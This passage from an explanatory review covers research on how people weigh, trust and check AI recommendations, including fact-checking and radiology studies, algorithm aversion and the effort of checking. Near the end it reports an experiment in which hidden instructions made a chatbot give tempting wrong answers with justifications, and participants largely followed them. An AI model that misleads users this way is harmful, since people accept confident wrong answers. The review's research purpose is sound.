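By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts from even odds and has information independent of the AI's should have *b* = *c* = 1. An exponent below 1 means that she underweights the corresponding source, and one above 1 means that she overweights it. The radiologists' exponents were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own information.

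Correlation neglect makes people revise their beliefs too much, and underweighting makes them revise too little, so the two mistakes can offset each other. The flag in the earlier worked example had a likelihood ratio of 8, which a doctor with an exponent of 0.26 would treat as about 1.7. If the flag partly repeats her blood tests, so that the correct ratio is 2, she is nearly right by accident. If the flag is entirely new evidence, the correct ratio is still 8, and she revises far too little.

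In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 Americans worked as amateur fact-checkers in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material, about two thirds of them true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, then gave their own. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web, and they earned more money for accurate answers. In a second stage that September, people judged 40 statements each under five different arrangements, including one without the AI's probabilities.

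Participants in the first stage classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have scored 73.3% by repeating the AI's verdict. They did much better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%. But they would have done better to follow the AI whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

To find out how much of this was bad reasoning, the researchers calculated the best accuracy possible given the AI's probability and the one each participant reported. It was 75.3%, compared with the participants' 73.3% over both stages. At least 7.7% of their wrong classifications therefore came from errors in updating. The true share may be higher, because participants may have known more than the single probability they reported could convey.

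The fact-checkers' exponents were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves. They weighted the AI's information roughly correctly but gave their own far too much weight. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1.

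Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a statement is true, while a person's own evidence alone would put it at 30%. With even odds to start from and independent information, the estimated exponents lead to these results:

| | Exponent for the AI | Exponent for own information | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |

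Someone with either group's exponents would wrongly overrule the AI, and an observer who saw only the final answers could not tell which mistake had been made. But evidence of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, whereas the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. The participants in their fact-checking experiment also had unusually good reasons to believe the AI. The instructions explained that its probabilities were calibrated, participants answered questions to show that they had understood this, and they saw the correct answer after every statement. Correlation neglect could do little harm because the participants' information overlapped only slightly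 with the AI's. The split between overconfidence and neglect of the AI also depends on assumptions, including that all participants combined information by the same rule.

### When the recommendation confirms what a person already thinks

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tests whether the kind of rule used for the radiologists describes people who receive a verdict instead of a probability. Over 160 rounds, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces. They gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of first and final beliefs. About half the participants also learned how the AI had been trained and how often it was right.

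On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict. They moved furthest when the verdict contradicted a confident belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. The pattern was the same whether or not they had the information about the AI's accuracy.

Bayes' theorem instead predicts relatively small movements from extreme starting points. Suppose the AI answers "over 21" three times as often for people over 21 as for people under 21. When it gives that answer, a Bayesian who was 50% sure that someone is over 21 rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while one who was 5% sure rises to about 14%, a gain of about 9. Changing the exponents in Grether's rule does not remove this pattern.

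A different rule predicted average beliefs better than the version of Grether's rule did, although it has one adjustable number rather than three. Under this rule, a person treats the verdict as a condition that her belief should meet. "More likely over 21" requires a probability of at least 50%. If she is already there, at 80% for example, she changes nothing. If she is below 50%, she moves part of the way towards it. Moving 30% of the way would take her from 5% to 18.5%, or from 40% to 43%. In the experiment, average movement stopped at a starting belief of about 62% after an "over 21" verdict and about 31% after an "under 21" verdict, rather than at 50%. Individuals varied a good deal, and fewer than half had a clear threshold of this kind.

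People who behave like this get no benefit from agreement, even when the source is reliable and independent. The judge-advisor experiment cannot easily detect this loss, because it measures how far people move towards the advice, and they have no distance to move when they already agree with it. The radiologists' exponents may still be right, since the radiologists saw probabilities, and in the original analysis Grether's rule with correlation neglect fitted their beliefs better than eleven other models did. Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no unique Bayesian answer when people do not know how an AI arrives at its verdicts.

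### Dividing the cases or assisting the person

If people combine information badly, an organisation can let the algorithm decide some cases and leave the rest to people. Amin and colleagues assume that the doctor is a Bayesian when they argue against replacing her. The fact-checkers were not Bayesians. The second stage of that experiment compared several ways of dividing the work between people and the algorithm.

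| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

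Showing people the AI's probabilities helped them, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either approach. Once the cases were divided, showing people the probabilities made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When the AI was confident, people overruled it too often, and when it was unsure, its probability gave them little information. In the radiology experiment, too, the best design gave cases either to the radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless the radiologists' mistakes could be corrected.

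In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used 5,000 of the statements to estimate the results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, Sol alone classified 86.4% correctly. The best division of the statements would still give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. This would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. If people instead made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points lower than full automation.

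Nobody has run this experiment with people. The projection assumes that they would respond to a probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, and would do equally well on the statements that are difficult for Sol. People may also have less left to contribute than it seems. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol would be wrong about 5% of the statements, not 14%.

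## Do people trust algorithms less than they trust other people?

Psychologists have reached opposite answers, largely because they have compared different things. People who have never seen an algorithm make a mistake often give its advice more weight than they give the same advice from a person. This preference weakens or reverses when people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, when the alternative is their own judgement, or when the decision seems to call for personal treatment. The results also depend on whether researchers ask people how much they trust an algorithm or record what they do with its advice.

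### What trust consists of

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. The model separates trust from trustworthiness, which has three parts. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain, *benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, and *integrity* is following principles that person finds acceptable. A patient might think highly of a surgeon's ability but doubt his benevolence, because the hospital pays him for each operation he recommends. The model also allows for some people being more willing than others to trust people in general.

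An algorithm can have ability, but it has no wishes, so it is hard to say what its benevolence would be. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See adapted theories of trust between people to machines such as autopilots and factory controls. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. This attitude depends on what she knows about the machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, with benevolence judged by the designers' intentions.

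Lee and See also explain why a person's reliance on a machine may not match her trust in it. Her beliefs about the machine shape her trust, which shapes her intention to use it, and she acts on that intention unless something prevents her. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she uses it.

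Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped.

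A person can be well calibrated on average and still trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a program is right about 95% of clear scans and 65% of blurred ones, and half of all scans are blurred. A radiologist who expects it to be right 80% of the time on any scan has the correct average, but she trusts it too little on clear scans and too much on blurred ones. Her trust has poor *resolution*, Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also want trust to be specific, so that someone can trust one function of a system and doubt another.

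Calibration is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can say whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire matches an accuracy of 80%. Even if the radiologist's trust were perfectly calibrated, she would not know from that alone when to follow the program, because that also depends on how good her own information is.

### Stated trust and actual choices

If trust is only one influence on reliance, trust questionnaires should predict behaviour imperfectly, which fits the modest correlation mentioned earlier. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found in two forecasting studies that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

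People may also sound more favourable to AI than they act. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies that compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human doing the same task. After adjusting for 21 other differences between the studies, such as the kind of task and whether participants could earn money for accuracy, it found that acceptance of AI was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes. Without these adjustments, there was no significant difference.

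Researchers still use questionnaires. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included subjective measures as well as records of decisions. The ratings help researchers find out why people act as they do.

### Trust, reliance and betrayal

Some philosophers think that trust is more than a confident expectation, and that psychologists who study trust in machines are studying something else. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that people who trust someone can be betrayed, while people who merely rely on someone can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will. In Baier's view, to trust someone is to accept that they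 could harm you through ill will or indifference, and to expect that they won't.

On Baier's account, nobody can really trust a program, because it has no good will to count on and cannot betray anyone. A radiologist can rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time, and she can trust the people behind it. A program that misses small clots has only failed, but a developer who knew about the problem and kept quiet has betrayed her and her patients. Questions about trust are therefore about the people who can be held accountable for what they did.

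Critics have replied that good will does not fully explain trust. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. People also say they feel betrayed by objects, such as a car that breaks down on the way to a wedding, though Baier's defenders can call this a figure of speech.

In "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude", C. Thi Nguyen argues that one important kind of trust is not questioning something. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold, so she can think about the climb. If she doubts the rope but has no other way down, she relies on it without trusting it. Nguyen thinks people trust search engines and their phones without questioning them, and feel betrayed when these fail because they had come to treat them almost as parts of themselves, like their own memory. People need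 this kind of trust because nobody has time to question everything, but it leaves them vulnerable to errors they don't check for.

On Nguyen's account, a radiologist trusts a program once she stops asking herself whether its negative findings are right. If she checks each finding before following it, she relies on the program without trusting it, however highly she would rate it on a questionnaire. A questionnaire may be a poor way to detect this kind of trust, because asking her whether the program is reliable makes her consider a question she had stopped asking.

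The disagreement is partly about which attitude to call trust, and Nguyen does not claim that his is the only kind. But someone who follows Baier will ask whether the developer and the hospital deserve trust and who is responsible when the program fails, while someone who follows Nguyen will ask which of the program's outputs a busy person can safely stop questioning. Both kinds of attitude could affect how people respond to a machine's mistakes. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw AI as an agent, and not just a tool, were more averse to being betrayed by it and held it to a higher standard.

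### What happens after people see an algorithm err

"Algorithm aversion" has several meanings. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, use it for people's preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. A looser sense covers people who prefer humans without clear evidence about which is better. The narrowest sense, and the most useful for studying recommendations, is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight for the same reason.

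Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They suspected that people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. For example, a driver may stop using a navigation app that picks a slow route, even though she would forgive herself for picking the same one.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results. Another group saw how the model had done on 15 students, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions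 or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was better than the participants but not impressive. It was off by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. People who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

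The same thing happened when the model was much better than the participants. In two further studies, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results.

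Part of this reaction may be reasonable. Someone who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect should think less of it after seeing it miss by 22 percentiles. The group that saw only the model's results got no feedback on their own predictions, so they had little reason to think they would do even worse. But these reasons don't justify the reaction of people who saw both their own results and the model's. They had the evidence a Bayesian would want, and for most of them the model had predicted better.

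In the first study, people who had seen both sets of results were about equally confident in the model (2.63 out of 5) and in themselves (2.66). But across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before choosing it.

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had to choose either a model or a human to make every forecast. They could not combine the two or follow the model only sometimes, so the studies did not measure how people use a recommendation. In four of the five studies, the human was the participant herself, so a preference for the human could have come from attachment to her own judgement. The researchers addressed this in the remaining study by having people choose between the model and another participant. Seeing the model err still put people off it, but they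 were more willing overall to choose the model over a stranger than participants in the first study had been to choose it over themselves.

### Identical advice with different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by giving everyone the same advice and changing only where they say it came from. Logg, Minson and Moore did this in several experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) and measured the weight of advice. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and could revise their guess. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm was an average.

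Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The result was similar for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

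Another experiment reused the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, but participants saw no results before choosing. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. The lower figure therefore reflects overconfidence in one's own judgement more than distrust of algorithms.

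The two sets of experiments are consistent once one looks at what people were comparing and what they had seen.

| Human alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen the algorithm's results? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The same advice, attributed to other people | No | More weight on the algorithm's advice |
| Another participant's estimate | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| One's own estimate | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
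| Another participant's estimate | Yes | Fewer chose the algorithm than among people who had not seen its results |
| One's own estimate | Yes | Fewer chose the algorithm than among people who had not seen its results |

People can favor an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's came from the estimates of 314 people. The best weight is about 0.5 for a single peer's advice and close to 1 for an average of 314 estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, which was much further below the best weight.

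Experts used advice differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave the photograph task and three forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The questions were about Tesla's sales, sanctions for a cyberattack, and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

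This is weak evidence that experts distrust algorithms in particular, since they discounted human advice too. The samples also differed in more than expertise, including gender (67 of the 70 professionals were men), and the comparison of accuracy rests on three events. One of these happened even though the advice gave it only a 12% chance, so anyone who ignored the advice was lucky.

Experts may also accept an algorithm's advice on some matters and not on others. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of people assessing investments in financial technology, and found that whether experts accepted AI's advice depended on what it advised. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge, which can be written down as rules or figures. They were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words.

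### Capability and personal treatment

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only when the AI seems more capable and the situation doesn't seem to call for treating somebody as an individual.

The results fit this prediction. People preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans elsewhere (*d* = −0.50). The effect size *d* is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time when *d* is 0.27, and about 36% of the time when it is −0.50.

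In a supplementary analysis without eight outlying results, Qin and colleagues give the effect for each combination:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People can therefore distrust an algorithm even when it has a reputation for accuracy. According to *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, an explanation of the research in the National Law Review, patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately from images. They think medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances. The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues is not clearly an exception, because its participants were predicting a stranger's tastes. Someone looking for her own partner might well want more personal advice.

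The framework predicts averages better than single studies. For tasks where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, 80% of true effects in new studies are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new experiment could find mild aversion to AI. The figure of −0.43 for capable AI in personal matters is based on only 14 samples. Preferences also looked more favourable to AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, and when each participant judged only one source rather than comparing two.

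The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. The most recent included papers are from 2022, so almost no participants could have been used to asking a chatbot for advice. Li and colleagues studied a smaller sample on an overlapping subject and found a slight overall preference for humans (*d* = −0.15), which was shrinking by about 0.02 a year after allowing for other differences between the studies. Such averages depend heavily on which tasks researchers happened to study. Li's team also found, as Qin and colleagues did, that people were much more accepting of AI when they thought it more capable than humans. People were less accepting when the task involved moral judgement or sensitive personal data.

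### Judging advice and acting on it

People may judge an AI's advice to be as good as a person's and still not want to act on it. In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, participants generally preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference in studies where they only evaluated it. For example, participants might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but be more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

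Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found that when people only evaluated answers to economic questions, they did not systematically favour answers from humans. This suggests that aversion to algorithms need not come from a belief that they give worse answers.

However, having to act cannot be enough to make people averse to algorithms. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments changed their own estimates, often with a prize at stake, and moved further towards advice from an algorithm than towards advice from people. But a wrong guess about a stranger's weight has almost no consequences, and the question has a definite answer. Choosing a health plan affects a person's own life, and she may want the adviser to understand her. The two findings are compatible if people want human advice mainly for decisions that matter to them personally.

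*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined what people look for in an AI adviser on such questions. The study measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, somebody who values caring for others above achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser recommends the party because being there shows that she cares. Another also recommends it, but because it will strengthen her reputation. The third appeals to care for the friendship but recommends staying at home, because she should not overextend herself.

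Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. This looks like a concern for what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, since people chose an adviser whose principles they accepted. But the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision had acceptable principles too, so they may also have wanted to hear a case for the other side. The study did not record whether anyone changed their mind, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking for it.

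The preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. This time, they could refuse all three advisers. For the same tasks, they refused 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser and 38% of the time when it would act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser, but not significantly more likely to refuse to let it act. Across their studies, Li and colleagues similarly found that people resisted AI less when it gave advice than when it carried out the task.

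Neither result shows how much of the reluctance is about AI. The participants who faced the dilemmas could not choose a human adviser, and they had to imagine how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Most people would presumably also rather consult a friend about an apology than have the friend deliver it.

### Attempts to reduce aversion

Attempts to make people more willing to use algorithms have had modest success on average. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an overall effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. These include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

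Another approach is to give people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Allowing only small adjustments is useful when the algorithm is better than the person, because small changes can do only limited harm. But a tight limit would hinder the sales planner in the earlier example, who needs to add 50 units for a promotion the algorithm does not know about.

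Greater willingness to use an algorithm does not make people better at spotting its mistakes. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to choose a single forecaster for all cases and usually chose the worse one, so hearing that thousands of others found a program useful would help them. But a radiologist has to decide whether to follow the program on each scan, and hearing this would not help with that decision.

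## When do people check a recommendation, and when do they simply accept it?

To judge whether a program is right about a scan, a radiologist has to study the scan herself, which takes time and concentration she could spend on the next patient. Psychologists have two main explanations for whether people check a recommendation or simply accept it. One is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. The other is that a ready answer often keeps people from starting to think, so they never make that comparison. There is some evidence for both. People catch more wrong answers when mistakes cost them money, but they still accept many they could have caught.

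### Effort and accuracy

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, argue that people have several strategies for making decisions and choose among them by balancing effort against accuracy. Someone comparing four flats on five features can weigh all twenty facts or just compare the four prices and take the cheapest. In computer simulations, some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of weighing everything and took much less effort, but a shortcut that did well on one kind of choice could do badly on another. People adapt their strategies to some extent, for example by looking at less information when they are short of time.

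The designers of early decision-support software expected people to use it to analyse problems more deeply. According to Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, studies had not confirmed this. People may have used the software to save themselves work instead, which was one of two competing hypotheses in Todd's earlier thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*. Todd and Benbasat later concluded that an aid leads people to a more accurate strategy if it makes that strategy at least as easy as the shortcut they would otherwise take.

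A recommendation makes accepting an answer almost effortless, but it may not make checking any easier. By Todd and Benbasat's principle, people will then tend to accept it. (Some explanations do make checking easier.)

### When checking is worth the effort

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who accepts without checking can expect to lose *pL*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average, because she misses some errors. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

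*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a program tells an accountant how to classify expenses. A wrong classification costs $200 to fix, checking one takes $10 of her time, and checking catches 60% of errors. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, checking saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, which is less than the $10 it costs, so she should accept the program's answer. If it is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves $12 on average, so she should check. She breaks even at an error rate of about 8.3%.

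The rule leaves out the mistakes that checking can introduce. Suppose the accountant also overturns 5% of the correct classifications she checks, and each of these mistakes also costs $200. At an error rate of 10%, they cost her $9 per check on average (0.9 × 0.05 × $200). The saving falls from $12 to $3, and she should go back to accepting the recommendations without checking. People who are bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones have less reason to check them.

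An average error rate can also mislead her. Suppose the program is wrong about 5% of domestic expenses and 25% of foreign ones, and she handles equal numbers of each. The average error rate is 15%. At that rate, checking saves $18 and costs $10, so she might decide to check everything. She would do better to check only the foreign expenses, where checking saves $30, and skip the domestic ones, where it saves only $6.

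In practice, people seldom know *p*. An accountant who never checks may not find out that the program has become less accurate, so an occasional check can be worth more than it saves on the expense being checked.

### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong one. In one of the five studies, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for a right one. The researchers conclude that overreliance is a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one, in which people weigh benefits against drawbacks. They do not see it as an inevitable flaw in human thinking. For example, they note that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from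 their boss.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, think feelings of trust play a larger part. They had 245 people judge whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, with recommendations from a program that was right on 15 of 20 questions. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost either 5 or 20. After each question, participants learned whether they had been right. The researchers compared several models of when people would accept a recommendation. One in which people moved between three levels of trust, depending partly on how the previous question had gone, predicted their choices better than one in which they compared the expected payoffs of accepting and rejecting.

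This counts against one version of the cost-benefit account, but not all versions. The payoff model had no term for mental effort, which is the main cost in the checking rule. People could also be using trust to keep track of *p*, since someone who has just seen the program make a mistake has some reason to expect another. However, the size of the penalty seemed to affect people's decisions mostly through their trust, which we would not expect under the checking rule.

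### How recommendations affect mental load

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988, helps explain why checking a recommendation is mentally demanding. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for only a few things at once. Sweller argued that students can use so much working memory to solve a problem that they have little left for learning from it. Most people also dislike mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis by Louise David and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

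A recommendation can reduce the mental effort a decision takes. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. They rated the task's difficulty at 3.66 out of 5 when they worked alone and about 2.85 when an AI made suggestions.

A recommendation can also add to people's mental workload, because they have to assess it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people who work with generative AI often have to review long drafts and multi-step plans. They must judge whether the AI has taken a sensible approach to the task, as well as whether the result is right. A radiologist can glance at a heat map, but if a program gives her a two-page report, she has to compare each statement with the scan.

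The same report can therefore save a radiologist work if she accepts it but add work if she checks it. When she is tired or distracted, checking takes more effort (*c* rises in the checking rule) and she is less likely to find an error (*d* falls). Both changes favour accepting the report.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds. *System 1* is fast, automatic and intuitive, while *System 2* is slow, deliberate and tiring. Daniel Kahneman made these names famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but the theories are older and come in many versions. Psychologists often illustrate them with a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately answer 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the total $1.20.

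In the psychologist Jonathan Evans's account, people start with a fast answer and think harder only if they notice a conflict or feel unsure. This could explain why they accept wrong recommendations. A fluent, confident recommendation gives them no sense that anything is wrong, so they never consider whether checking it is worth the effort.

Critics doubt that there are two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the theories are too vague to test properly. David Melnikoff and John Bargh pointed out in 2018 that the features that supposedly define each system often don't occur together. An experienced driver, for example, steers with almost no effort but does so intentionally and can stop. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, often the same ones. Evans and Keith Stanovich have replied that the only essential difference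 is that slow thinking needs working memory. Speed and the other features usually accompany this difference but don't have to.

Even if the distinction between fast and slow thinking holds, fast thinking is not always worse. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans may see in a second that the program is wrong, and a novice may think for ten minutes and talk herself into a plausible mistake. So the time someone spends on a recommendation is a poor measure of how well they checked it.

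### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that dual-process theories are incomplete because they assume all thinking happens in the brain. Shaw and Nave add a *System 3*, the reasoning people get from AI, and distinguish two ways of using it. In *cognitive offloading*, a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when she uses a calculator. In *cognitive surrender*, she adopts the AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny.

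They tested this with seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions.

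People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

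The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and the study did not record what participants would have answered without it. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If this drop came only from the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted it, their accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. This suggests that about a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced right ones, and that most of the rest matched mistakes they would have made anyway.

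The second study gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for participants with no time limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a time limit and a correct chatbot were thus more accurate than people with neither. The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to, and it did not make those who consulted the chatbot follow its wrong answers more often.

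In the third study, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

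| Share of questions answered correctly | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
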